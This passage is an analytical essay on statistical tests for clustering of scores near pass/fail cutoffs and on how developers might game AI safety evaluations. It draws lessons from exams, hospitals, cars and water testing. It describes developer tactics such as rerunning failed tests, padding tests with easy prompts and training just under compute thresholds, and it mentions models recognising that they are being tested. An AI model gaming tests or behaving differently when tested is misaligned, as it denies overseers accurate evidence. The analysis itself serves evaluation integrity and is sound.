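One method compares the counts near the cutoff with a smooth curve fitted to the other results, as Jensen and colleagues did with payments at Spar Nord. Suppose a test requires a score of at least 80, and the curve predicts 40 models in each one-point bin. If the bins for 77, 78 and 79 hold 25 models each and the bin for 80 holds 85, there are 45 fewer models than predicted just below the cutoff and 45 more at it. This match suggests that developers moved 45 models across the cutoff. If the same 45 were missing but the bin for 80 held the predicted 40, it would be more likely that developers never published those results.

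Density tests look only at the line itself. The density at a given score is the number of results per point of score around it. In the standard test, which McCrary introduced in 2008, the analyst estimates the density at the cutoff *c* twice, once from the results above it and once from those below, and tests whether the difference is zero:

$$\text{jump} = f(c^+) - f(c^-)$$

McCrary's test requires the analyst to sort the results into bins first. *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (Cerqueti and Ventura, 2026) describes later improvements, including a method published by Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma in 2020 that needs no bins. The analyst still has to choose the type of curve to fit on each side of the cutoff and how to weight results by their distance from it, and these choices can affect the result.

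The simplest test is to count the results that fall within a short distance of the cutoff on each side. The analyst assumes that, without manipulation, each of these results is equally likely to fall on either side. If 15 of 20 pass, the binomial distribution gives about a 4 percent chance of a split at least that uneven in either direction.

### Why every test needs an assumption about smoothness

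Unless the analyst limits how sharply the density of scores can change without clustering, a test's power (its chance of detecting real clustering) is no greater than its false-alarm rate. A test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would then detect real clustering at most 5 percent of the time. This is because a density that doubles at exactly 80 can be almost identical to one that doubles gradually between 79.99 and 80.01, and no realistic amount of data would distinguish them. *Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (Bertanha and Moreira, 2016) proves several results of this kind.

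When results cluster at one exact value, the proof covers only tests whose outcome does not flip with tiny changes in the data, though Bertanha and Moreira note that this includes most tests in practical use. The proof does not cover a test that looks for exact repeats of one number. But rounding also produces exact repeats, so such a test could give a false positive.

An analyst therefore has to assume that scores unaffected by the cutoff would form a fairly smooth distribution. The finding is only as reliable as that assumption, which is doubtful for some safety tests. Many models may score close to 100 percent on a refusal test, with the number of models doubling for every extra point. If the pass mark is 99, two thirds of the results within one point of it will pass even if every developer ignores the cutoff. Narrowing the window to half a point on each side reduces the share to 59 percent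 but leaves fewer results to count.

Most test scores are also discrete, meaning they can take only certain values. *AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark that checks language models against current Australian clinical policy, has 137 scored items and a threshold of 95 percent. Each item is worth about 0.73 percentage points. Two possible scores fall between 94 and 95 percent (129 and 130 correct answers), but only one falls between 95 and 96 (131 correct). If ten models got each of these three scores, a chart with one-point bins would show 20 models just below the threshold and 10 just above it, only because of where the possible scores fall.

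Rounding can create the opposite impression. In the example test of 500 prompts with a limit of 1 percent, the rates for models with 3 to 7 unsafe answers all round to 1 percent. Models with 6 or 7 unsafe answers fail the test, but a table of whole percentages would list them at 1 percent, adding to the cluster of apparent passes.

Cerqueti and Ventura credit Frandsen with a version of McCrary's test for discrete scores, which uses the number of scores on each side of the cutoff. They object that unequal counts don't show that scores behave differently on the two sides. Their own test compares the shape of the distribution above and below the cutoff. It divides each side at points given by Benford's law, a formula for how often each leading digit occurs in many collections of data, so the analyst has several fewer choices to make. But asymmetry around the cutoff counts as a warning sign in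 this test, and a distribution of refusal scores that rises steeply toward 100 would be asymmetric even without clustering.

### Retests and opposing motives

A jump in density can occur even if nobody can control a score precisely. *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Ishihara and Sawada, 2020) starts with a teacher who gains from passing a student but prefers to add as few marks as possible. The teacher raises marks only for students who have just failed, and only up to the pass mark, which produces a pile of scores at the pass mark and a gap just below it. Random error in the final marks would spread out the pile, but the gap would remain because the teacher changes only failing marks.

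Letting students retake an exam only after failing has a similar effect. Ishihara and Sawada point out that such retakes move some students from fail to pass and none from pass to fail. Retesting only the AI models that fail would do the same. Suppose 400 equally good models get scores spread evenly from 70 to 90 by luck alone, with 100 in each five-point band and a pass mark of 80. The 200 that fail take the test again, and 50 of them land in each band. The final counts are 50, 50, 150 and 150. The density triples at the pass mark, which a density test would detect, but an analyst looking for a narrow pile of scores at 80 would find none.

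A smooth distribution doesn't prove that everyone behaved honestly. McCrary warned that it proves little without further assumptions, and Ishihara and Sawada show that one sufficient assumption is that all harmful manipulation pushes results in the same direction. This assumption might not hold for AI developers. On a test of dangerous capability, one company may want a low score to avoid extra safeguards, while another may welcome a high score as proof that its model is powerful. If manipulation moved equal numbers of results across the cutoff in each direction, the counts would look normal.

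### Clustering in medical prediction models

The closest large body of evidence on predictive models comes from medicine. White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, studied reported scores for models that estimate a patient's risk, for instance the risk of dying after admission to intensive care. Researchers usually score such a model by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If one patient who died and one who survived are drawn at random, the AUC is the chance that the model gave the higher risk to the one who died:

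$$\text{AUC} = P(\text{risk}_{\text{died}} > \text{risk}_{\text{survived}})$$

A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. On one common scale, a model is acceptable from 0.7, excellent from 0.8 and outstanding above 0.9. Other papers use different labels for the same ranges, and in one of them 0.6 is acceptable. White and colleagues thought these thresholds had no scientific basis but suspected that researchers aim for them.

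The researchers downloaded all of PubMed, a database of medical research, and wrote a program that searched more than 19 million abstracts. It found 306,888 AUC values in 96,986 abstracts. About 31 percent were the upper or lower ends of confidence intervals, which the researchers analysed separately. They sorted the rest into bins 0.01 wide and fitted a smooth curve, called a spline, to the counts. The curve was too stiff to follow a spike in a single bin, so they could find unusual bins by comparing it with the actual counts.

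There were clear excesses of results just above the thresholds of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and shortfalls below them, involving thousands of unexpected results. The confidence interval endpoints, which don't have labels attached to them as these thresholds do, were generally distributed more smoothly.

Many abstracts compare several models, so a few papers with long lists of results might have distorted the analysis. White and colleagues therefore repeated it using only the highest AUC in each abstract, and also using only values from the results sections of abstracts. The jumps remained in both cases. Because journals might prefer papers with "excellent" models, the researchers also checked *PLOS ONE*, which welcomes negative findings and does not select papers for impact or novelty. Its papers also had many more values just above 0.8 than just below. This suggests that authors contribute to the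 pattern, not only editors. It doesn't show what the authors did, because someone with an AUC of 0.79 could have reworked the analysis or never submitted the paper.

The program also made mistakes, such as picking up figures for drug doses, where "area under the curve" means something else. In a sample of 300 abstracts that the researchers read, it was right for about 93 percent of those with no AUC and 98 percent of those with one. At exactly 0.7 and 0.8, it sometimes mistook a description of the threshold for a result. The bins below the thresholds included these values as their upper limits, so the errors inflated the counts there, and correcting them would make the jumps larger.

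White and colleagues excluded 2,106 values reported to only one decimal place, because a result written as "0.8" could have been rounded from anything between 0.75 and 0.85. But some authors would have written 0.80 as "0.8", and those results belonged in the bin just below the jump. The exclusion could therefore explain some of the shortfall below 0.8, but not the excess above it.

The researchers also found too few AUC values between 0.54 and 0.55 and too many between 0.56 and 0.57, which they had not predicted. They read 300 abstracts with a value of 0.57 and ruled out extraction errors. They suggest that authors avoid values that look too close to chance. That may be right, but they proposed it only after seeing the data, and the distribution of honest AUC values may instead be less smooth than they assumed. The jumps at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 are more convincing because the researchers predicted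 them.

Like safety testers, the designers of medical models can choose which data to leave out, try several random seeds, and report the best of many versions. But no regulator was going to act on their scores, and the reward for a good score was a better chance of publication. The study therefore shows that people who build predictive models respond to thresholds even when the thresholds are only labels, but it doesn't show how AI companies respond to stronger consequences.

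### The dispute over p-values

White and colleagues consider the jumps in AUC values less extreme than the better-known jump in p-values, which are published far more often just below 0.05 than just above it. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The jumps in AUC values may be smaller because AUC has several thresholds instead of one, and because some authors treat the p-value as their most important result.

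Researchers disagree about how to interpret the excess of p-values just below 0.05. Some of it may come from p-hacking, which means reanalysing data until the result is significant, and some from journals or authors leaving insignificant results unpublished. A small part may arise without either practice. If a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, its p-value will fall between 0.04 and 0.05 about 2.7 percent of the time and between 0.05 and 0.06 about 2.1 percent of the time. So among such studies, about 56 percent of p-values between 0.04 and 0.06 would be significant.

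If authors then publish only half of their insignificant results, the figure rises to 72 percent. The number of published p-values now drops sharply at 0.05, but they don't pile up just below it, as they would if researchers p-hacked only until their results became significant. Selective publication and p-hacking often occur together, and an analyst who doesn't know what the distribution would look like without them can't easily tell how much each contributes.

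### Telling the causes of clustering apart

The same difficulty would arise with AI safety scores, because several kinds of behaviour leave similar traces.

| Cause | Pattern in published scores | Evidence that would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers improve models until they pass | Pile at the cutoff, gap on the failing side | Scores on held-out tests rise by a similar amount |
| Gaming aimed at the cutoff | Pile at the cutoff, gap on the failing side | Scores on held-out tests rise much less |
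| Retesting after a fail | Fewer fails, with extra passes spread over a range of scores | A log of every test run |
| Selective publication | Fewer fails, no extra passes | A register of tests made before the results are known |
| Rounding | Piles at round numbers, including ones that are not cutoffs | The raw counts of answers |

To separate real improvement from gaming, an investigator would have to retest the models that barely passed, using new questions. If models that scored 80 to 81 trail models that scored 84 to 85 by much more on the new questions than on the original ones, gaming or lucky scores are more likely than real improvement.

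The sharpness of a cluster may also indicate how it arose. Suppose the cutoff is 80. A developer that improves a model to reach that score and tests it only once will miss by a few points in either direction, which spreads the scores out. A developer that keeps adjusting and testing until the reported score reaches 80 will land at or just above it. A very sharp cluster therefore suggests repeated testing, but it doesn't show whether the adjustments made the model safer.

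### How much data AI safety would need

No published study seems to have tested AI safety results for clustering near cutoffs. The nearest evidence concerns embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) reran these models with many prompts and compared the scores with those that developers had reported on MTEB, a standard benchmark. Most reported scores were above the median across prompts. The paper likens this to p-hacking, but notes that developers may simply have reported the prompt that worked best during development. The reported prompt may also have been the one the model was designed for. MTEB has no pass mark, so the finding concerns favourable reporting in general rather than clustering near a cutoff.

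A short calculation shows how many results a direct study would need. Suppose that half of all results near a cutoff should fall on the passing side, but developers' behaviour raises the share to 65 percent. To detect this with 80 percent power and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the simple count needs

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.65 \times 0.35}}{0.65 - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 85$$

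The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the power. The formula is an approximation, and an exact binomial test needs about 90. The number required depends heavily on the size of the effect:

| Share of results near the line that pass | Results needed near the line |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 75% | 29 |

If 65 percent of results near the threshold are passes, that already implies a lot of manipulation. Developers would have to push three in ten narrow fails over the threshold or leave almost half of them unpublished. The 85 results must also all be near the threshold, so if only a quarter of published scores are that close, the study needs about 340 scores in total.

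No shared safety metric and cutoff has nearly that many results. Most companies state their thresholds in words, and xAI's numerical limit applied only to its own models and lasted only months. On research tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.6124, both just above Anthropic's cutoff of 0.6. The company would have wanted to avoid that side of the cutoff, but two results can't establish a pattern.

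Independent researchers have larger sets of comparable scores. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) measured the share of safe responses for 20 models, from 52.4 percent for Cohere's Command R to 86.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Even if all 20 scores had been close to a cutoff, a test based on how many fell just above it would have had only about a 25 percent chance of detecting clustering if the true proportion above the cutoff was 65 percent. The scores also came from outside testers and had no effect on release, so the developers had no reason to aim for a particular score.

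If five developers each released four models a year and reported all their scores against one cutoff, and a quarter of those scores fell near it, collecting 85 useful results would take 17 years. In that time the models, and probably the test, would change completely.

Pooling scores from different tests could speed up the search for clustering. An analyst could record each score's distance from its own cutoff, in standard errors, and combine the results. Researchers can already pool p-values because studies of very different subjects share the 0.05 threshold. But developers don't always publish the cutoff, the number of test items or every attempt, and a narrow pass may matter much more to a company on one test than on another. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation problems, also warns that differences in prompts and test procedures can be as large as a small gap between two scores.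 The analyst might therefore mistake differences in procedure for distance from the cutoff.

The score needed to pass may differ from the published cutoff. Under *AusClinBench*'s rule, a model passes only if its entire confidence interval is above 95 percent, fails only if the entire interval is below, and otherwise gets no verdict. With 137 scored items, a model needs at least 136 correct answers (99.3 percent) to pass and fails with 125 or fewer (91.2 percent). A developer seeking a pass would aim for 99.3 percent, so an analyst would need to look for clustering there rather than at 95 percent. The benchmark's threshold was also raised from 90 to 95 percent after some results were known, so an analyst would have to treat results from before and after that change separately.

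### Training compute as a shared line

Training compute is the closest thing to a numerical threshold that many developers share. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The US AI Diffusion Framework used 10^26 (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). Developers below the EU threshold avoid several duties, so they have a reason to stay below it.

The incentive is recent. The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines only since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the July 2026 changes to the Act did not postpone these duties.

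Developers may have less reason than it seems to stay just under the 10^25 threshold. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers* explains that a developer above the threshold can present evidence that its model poses no such risk.

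Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, has the most detailed public count. In mid-2025 it listed 33 models that it estimated were above 10^25 FLOP and 22 more that were probably below but might not be. It gave numerical estimates for 25 of the 33, and six of these were within 20 percent of the threshold. Developers don't appear to have been avoiding the threshold, but the list dates from before the duties took effect. Epoch AI was also searching for models above the threshold, so the list is not a complete record of those just below it.

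The compute estimates are too rough to show which side of the threshold many models are on, and so too rough to reveal a cluster just under it. When a developer doesn't publish enough detail, Epoch AI infers the compute from the model's benchmark scores. On models with known compute, this method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent range from 1.1 to 5. It put Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25, well above the threshold, though the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, each estimated at 1.6 × 10^25, could also be below the threshold if their estimates were off by the average amount. For Inflection-2.5, a calculation from its developer's statement gave 8.4 × 10^24, but Epoch AI counted it as 10^25 because it outperformed Inflection-2, which used that much compute.

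Missing data add to the problem. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports about 70 notable base models for 2023, but only 44 had known compute figures. A developer that has deliberately stayed just under the threshold may be especially reluctant to publish its figure.

The most advanced developers are now too far above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP to avoid it. According to a summary by Epoch AI, the largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the threshold. Avoidance is more plausible among smaller developers, and more of them are approaching the threshold. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to cross it within months and reported that the Commission had not committed to raising it. Kumar and Manning forecast between 103 and 306 models above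 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, but most of those may be too far above the threshold to be useful in a statistical test for clustering.

*The Limits of Thresholds*, by the AI developer Cohere, warns that compute thresholds could encourage companies to game the threshold instead of addressing risks. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes one way to do this. A developer could train a model with slightly less compute than the threshold, add new untrained parts, and then train only those parts, again using less compute than the threshold. This works only if regulators count the stages separately, because the total could exceed the threshold. The AI Act refers to the cumulative amount of compute, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommends counting by default all computation that directly contributes to the finished model's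 parameters.

*The EU is asking for feedback on frontier AI regulation* summarises rules that the Commission put out for consultation in 2025. Under these rules, a modified version of an existing model could face new duties if the modification used more than a third of the original model's compute and changed its capabilities. The compute threshold would be 10^25 FLOP for an original trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and 3 × 10^25 FLOP for one trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Because the threshold varies with the original model, an analyst would have to look for clustering near one third in the ratio of modification compute to original compute. Epoch AI's counts can't be used for this, because Epoch AI doesn't count versions built by further training as separate models.

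Developers also have ordinary reasons to use less compute. Pinsent Masons mentions lower development costs, which became a stronger motive after the Chinese company DeepSeek showed what a model could do with less computing power. Erben and colleagues note that better algorithms make models more capable with the same compute, and that some recent models improve by using more compute to answer questions instead of in training. A general shift toward smaller training runs would put more models below 10^25 even if no developer were trying to avoid the law.

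However, cost savings alone would not make developers stop at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. A convincing test would look for an excess of models just below 10^25 that was absent before August 2025 and has no counterpart just below a figure with no legal meaning, such as 5 × 10^24. This would require accurate compute figures from developers on both sides of the threshold. Notifications to the Commission cannot provide them, because developers only have to notify it if they reach the threshold or expect to.

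## Evidence from pass/fail rules in other fields

Schools, hospitals, carmakers and water suppliers produce far more results than AI developers do, and researchers have studied in detail how they respond to cutoffs. In the most useful cases, researchers could check whether a better score meant a better outcome because they had a second measurement that did not count toward passing, such as fuel use on real roads or deaths after a hospital visit.

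### School exams in New York and Chicago

In the 2000s, high-school pupils in New York State had to pass five core exams, called Regents examinations, to graduate. They needed 65 out of 100 for the standard diploma and 55 for a lower one that the state was phasing out. Teachers from the pupil's own school graded the papers. In mathematics and science, the state told schools to regrade any paper that scored from 60 to 64. It did not require them to regrade papers that had narrowly passed.

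In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues analysed 1.63 million core exams that pupils in New York City took between 2004 and 2010. They compared the number of scores near each cutoff with a smooth curve fitted to the other scores, using only first attempts so that retakes could not create a cluster. They estimated that teachers had pushed 5.7 percent of all exams over a cutoff, including about 44 percent of those that would otherwise have fallen just short.

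Dee and colleagues found no surplus of scores just below the range that schools graded twice. If graders had only been correcting mistakes on the second look, they would have moved some scores down into that area. In mathematics and science, where a grader could usually add a single point, almost all the extra passes were at exactly 55 or 65. Pupils couldn't have aimed for those scores, because only graders had the charts for converting raw marks into final scores. The city's tests for younger pupils also had high stakes, but the state graded them centrally, and their scores showed no jump at the cutoff.

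The teachers' motive is less clear. Pressure on schools does not seem to explain it, since teachers manipulated 60 percent of scores just short of a cutoff before New York began to judge schools by their results, and 42 percent afterwards. In a randomised experiment from 2007 to 2010, some schools could earn staff bonuses that depended partly on Regents pass rates. Teachers there manipulated 41 percent of such scores, compared with 44 percent in schools without the bonus. Dee and colleagues think that many teachers wanted to spare pupils the consequences of a narrow fail, and that this had become a cultural norm. The practice lasted longest where the same teachers stayed. Incentives mattered more in Chicago, according to earlier work by Jacob and Levitt that Dee and colleagues cite. It found cheating in about 5 percent of the city's elementary classrooms, and the cheating responded strongly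 to fairly small changes in incentives.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported the suspicious scores in February 2011. The state banned the second grading that May, and the city then moved grading to central sites, where teachers marked papers from other schools. About half of the city's high schools switched in June 2012 and the rest by June 2013, so researchers can separate the effects of the two reforms.

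| June exams | Grading rule | Schools that switched in 2012 | Other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Own school, second grading allowed | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011 | Own school, second grading banned | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012 | Central grading in the first group only | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| 2013 | Central grading everywhere | none found | none found |

The percentages are the share of scores near the cutoff of 65 that were manipulated by teachers. Bad publicity came at the same time as the ban and could explain part of the fall in 2011. The 2012 result is more convincing, because manipulation disappeared in the schools that switched to central grading and hardly changed in the others. Dee and colleagues never observed central grading without the ban, so they can't say whether central grading would have worked alone.

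Raising a pupil's score over the cutoff increased their chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but reduced their chance of meeting the requirements for an advanced diploma by about 10 points. These false passes removed pupils' reason to learn the material. Once the manipulation stopped, most of the pupils who now failed narrowly studied further and retook the exam, and some then scored well above 65.

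Cutoffs can also change who gets attention before the test. In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) studied Chicago schools after the city in 1996, and the federal government in 2002, introduced proficiency requirements meant to raise standards for everyone. Both times, reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range but not among the least academically advantaged. The likely reason is that teachers concentrated on pupils who were close to the required standard. The basic cutoff model predicts this, since helping someone pass is worthwhile only if the gap is small. This could happen without cheating, and the pupils in the middle may have learned more.

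### The four-hour target in English hospitals

From 2004, English hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98 percent of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the figure to 95 percent in 2010. Managers who repeatedly missed the target were likely to lose their jobs. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed it in a given week was fined $300 for each patient who had stayed more than four hours, about twice what it earned from an average emergency patient.

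Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, compare England's health targets with Soviet production targets. They define gaming to include "hitting the target and missing the point" and letting performance slip where no target applies. A voter raised one example with Tony Blair during the 2005 election campaign. Family doctors had to see patients within 48 hours, so many practices met the target by refusing to book appointments any further ahead, even for patients who wanted to come the following week.

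Bevan and Hood argue that when an organisation reports meeting a target, the government may be unable to tell whether all is well. The organisation may have neglected work that nobody measures, met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or missed the target and falsified the data. They also expect gaming to spread, because managers who report honestly see others do better by gaming. Good performers may hold back too, since a regulator may base next year's target on this year's result. They quote a saying about Soviet factories that "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent".

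All of this gives reason to distrust the recorded lengths of stay in English emergency departments, which show a very large spike at four hours. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, nevertheless found that the four-hour target probably saved many lives. They had no records of waiting times from before the target and no English hospitals without it, so they used the spike to estimate what would have happened without the target. They estimated that it shortened affected patients' stays by 21 minutes on average, and by 59 minutes for patients who left within four hours only because of it.

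They then had to separate the effect of faster care from the effect of a change in the mix of patients. Suppose that, without a target, 2 percent of patients who leave just before four hours would die within a month, and 4 percent of those who leave later. If the target moves enough later patients into the earlier group to make up half of it, that group's death rate should be 3 percent. An observed rate of 2.6 percent would suggest that faster care had prevented deaths. If staff had only recorded false times, the rate would still be 3 percent.

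Gruber and colleagues estimated that the target cut deaths within 30 days by 14 percent among affected patients. After a year the reduction was 3 percent, mainly because more patients had died of other causes by then, so the same number of lives saved was a smaller share of the total. Gruber and colleagues kept the 14 percent figure when they published the study in 2023. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute, used the estimates to calculate that the target prevented around 15,000 deaths in 2012–13 alone, at a cost per year of healthy life close to what the health service normally accepts.

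The calculation assumes that staff did not pick healthier patients to move forward. If they did, the expected death rate would be too high and some of the apparent reduction in deaths would not be real. Gruber and colleagues compared the patients' recorded characteristics and found little meaningful difference, but staff can see things at the bedside that are not in the records.

Hospitals did distort some decisions to meet the target. They ordered more tests and admitted more patients to wards. Many of the extra admissions involved hardly any treatment and seem to have been a way to end the recorded wait. The extra admissions raised government payments for inpatient care by roughly 5 percent. They, rather than the shorter waits, might also have saved the lives. To test this, Gruber and colleagues compared patients of differing severity, because the target had shortened their waits by different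 amounts. They also compared patients who arrived when the wards were more or less crowded, because crowding mainly affected the chance of admission. The reduction in deaths varied with severity but not with crowding, which points to the shorter waits. In a column for VoxEU, they accept that this comparison does not prove the cause. Patients of differing severity also differ in ways other than how long they wait.

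Later work also supports some limit on waiting. Black (2022) objected to the health service's plan to abolish the target, arguing in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality* that stays much longer than four hours noticeably increase deaths among admitted patients. Even Bevan (2009), in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, argued that the targets had brought real improvements in care.

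The hospital cluster at four hours therefore looks as suspicious as the exam cluster at 65 in New York, but it has a different meaning. Seeing a patient sooner usually helps the patient, whereas adding a mark to an essay does nothing for what the pupil knows. The harm from clustering depends on whether the easiest way to reach the cutoff also serves the goal. In AI testing, training a model to withhold dangerous instructions would be like seeing the patient sooner, while rerunning a failed test until the model passes would be like adding a mark to the essay.

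### Cars built for the test

Around 2007, European governments began to tie fuel-economy standards and taxes to laboratory ratings of fuel consumption. Carmakers benefited from lower ratings, so they had a reason to make cars that used less fuel and also cars that did well in the laboratory. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2021) separated these effects by comparing the official ratings with records of the fuel drivers actually used.

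The gap between laboratory and on-road fuel use grew after the policies began. Cars of the 2014 model year used, on average, more than 50 percent more fuel on the road than in the laboratory, and the pattern was similar for all carmakers. Reynaert and Sallee calculate that about 65 percent of the measured improvement since the policies began did not occur on the road. If a car's rating improved by 2 litres per 100 kilometres, for example, its real fuel use fell by only about 0.7 litres. Across Europe, the missing savings in carbon emissions were worth about $1.2 billion a year from 2010 to 2014, at $40 per ton.

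Carmakers in this case gained from any improvement in their score, rather than from crossing a single threshold, but the case still shows how a known test can lose its meaning over several years while every official figure improves. In their simulations, Reynaert and Sallee also found that car buyers usually gained on balance from the gaming, even though it fooled them, because cheaper compliance lowered prices. Buyers therefore had little reason to object, while the harm from the extra carbon fell on everyone else. Customers of an AI company may be in a similar position. A weak safeguard that passes its test may suit them because it refuses less, and any serious harm would mostly fall on other people.

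Ito and Sallee (2018) found in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* that Japanese carmakers made cars heavier in response to fuel-economy rules. The fuel economy required in Japan falls in steps as a car's weight increases. If cars under 1,500 kilograms had to travel 15 kilometres on a litre and heavier cars only 13, a 1,490-kilogram car that travels 14 kilometres would fail, but it would pass if its maker added 10 kilograms.

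According to E2e, a university research group on energy efficiency, the data covered ten years and two rule changes, and vehicle weights clustered around the steps. In an earlier draft, Ito and Sallee put the share of vehicles that clustered there at 10 percent. They estimated the cost to society at $1,500 for each car whose weight the rules had changed, because heavier cars impose costs on others, for example in crashes. Weighing the cars again could not have exposed a false result, because they did weigh more, but the rule had rewarded extra weight that nobody wanted.

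An AI rule creates the same loophole if its cutoff depends on a model's category. If coding assistants faced a looser limit on dishonesty than general chatbots, a developer whose model narrowly exceeded the chatbot limit could present it as a coding assistant, even if many people used it for conversation.

### Extra samples of drinking water

American water suppliers regularly test for coliform bacteria, which can indicate contamination. Under the federal Total Coliform Rule, a larger supplier was in violation in any month when more than 5 percent of its samples tested positive. A supplier with three positives in 40 samples, or 7.5 percent, exceeded the limit. If it took another 20 samples and all were clean, its rate fell to 5 percent and it complied, even though it still had three positive samples.

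In *Sampling out*, Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead (2009) examined whether water systems took extra samples to avoid violations, using monthly data from more than 500 Massachusetts systems between 1993 and 2003. Because a careful supplier might also test more, the researchers checked which systems took extra samples. The systems that could avoid the most violations this way were also the most likely to do it. Without the practice, a significant number of additional violations would have occurred.

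Extra samples reliably lower the share of a water supplier's samples that fail only if the supplier can expect the extra ones to be clean. If 8 percent of its water were contaminated and it sampled at random, 20 further samples would all be clean only 19 percent of the time. A supplier that chose taps where it expected good water would get 20 clean samples much more often.

The same is true of the 500-prompt safety test that allows 1 percent unsafe answers. A model that gives 10 unsafe answers has a rate of 2 percent and fails. If the developer adds 500 prompts that the model is sure to handle safely, the rate falls to 1 percent and the model passes. Adding 500 prompts drawn at random from the same population would help an unsafe model very little. An outsider who sees only the final percentage can't tell which kind of prompts the developer added.

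American regulators have since changed the water rule. The State of Oregon's *EPA Revised Total Coliform Rule* explains that the limit now applies to *E. coli*, a more reliable sign of faecal contamination. A supplier exceeds the limit if repeat tests confirm *E. coli*, even when samples from elsewhere are clean, or if it fails to take the required repeat samples.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

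| | Schools, hospitals, cars and water | AI safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of subjects | 1.63 million exams; 13.6 million emergency visits in one year; over 500 water systems | A few leading developers, each with a few models a year |
| Who measures | Often the organisation that benefits from a pass | Usually the developer |
| Can someone measure again? | An exam paper or a car, yes; a hospital visit, no | An automated test, yes, for anyone with access to the same model |
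| Cost of gaming | From one mark on an essay to a redesigned car | From one rerun of a test to a new round of training |
| Penalty if caught | Often none for conduct that the rules allowed | Mostly loss of reputation, with fines possible under the EU's AI Act |

The sizes of these effects cannot be assumed to hold for AI evaluations. Teachers manipulated 44 percent of narrow fails in New York because of that city's grading rules and customs, so the figure is no basis for estimating the share of narrow fails that an AI company would turn into passes. Even within New York, the figure ranged from 24 percent in some schools to 56 percent in others. There are also so few leading AI developers that the practices of one or two could largely determine any average.

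The lesson about who does the measuring applies best to AI evaluations. Manipulation in New York fell sharply when teachers could no longer regrade papers that had narrowly failed, and disappeared when they stopped grading their own school's papers. An AI developer that grades its own model has the same opportunities, because it knows the cutoff, sees how close the score is, and can decide to re-examine the result. But central graders in New York only had to mark finished papers, while an outside evaluator also has to bring out the AI model's abilities, which takes skill, time and access that the developer may not grant.

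An outside grader can also do little about preparation for a known test. European carmakers could build cars to suit the laboratory's procedure, so they did not need to alter any readings. Similarly, an independent tester would report a correct but misleading score for a model tuned to the format of a public refusal test.

AI is easier to study than these other fields in one respect, because a tester can put the same 10,000 prompts to the same saved model a year later, which nobody can do with a patient. But an AI model may recognise that it is being tested, whereas a car usually cannot detect that its driver is keeping a fuel diary. The hospital study could detect a 14 percent change in deaths because deaths are common enough among emergency patients. Biological attacks are too rare for a count of them to show whether a cutoff had prevented any. For everyday harms, the closest equivalent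 to fuel use on the road is the rate of unsafe answers in real conversations, and the developers hold those records.

The evidence only partly fits the prediction from incentive models that people game a threshold less when gaming is harder. Consistent with that prediction, Dee and colleagues found less manipulation on a chemistry exam that had only multiple-choice questions, where a teacher would have had to change an answer instead of grading an essay generously. But Japanese carmakers went as far as redesigning cars when enough was at stake. Many ways of moving an AI score take much less effort, such as choosing a more lenient grading model, so a developer may not need a strong motive to use them. In most schools, the New York teachers had no bonus to gain. An engineer who sincerely believes that a model is safe may see a narrow fail much as those teachers did, as bad luck that a second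 look should correct.

Penalties could deter such an engineer only if the second look broke a rule. In the other fields, the rules often allowed comparable practices. New York State had told teachers to regrade narrow fails, the coliform rule counted every extra sample, and Japanese law allowed carmakers to sell heavier cars. The EU can now fine AI developers, but a company that retests a model after a fail, or chooses whichever of two defensible scoring methods gives the better result, may well be following every rule that applies to it.

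## Evaluation designs that reduce the effect of a cutoff

Evaluators and regulators can change the rules that allow such practices. Some designs make it harder to pass by luck, and others reduce the benefit of passing narrowly. Most of the support for these designs comes from calculation or from other fields, because AI developers have little experience with them.

### Guard bands

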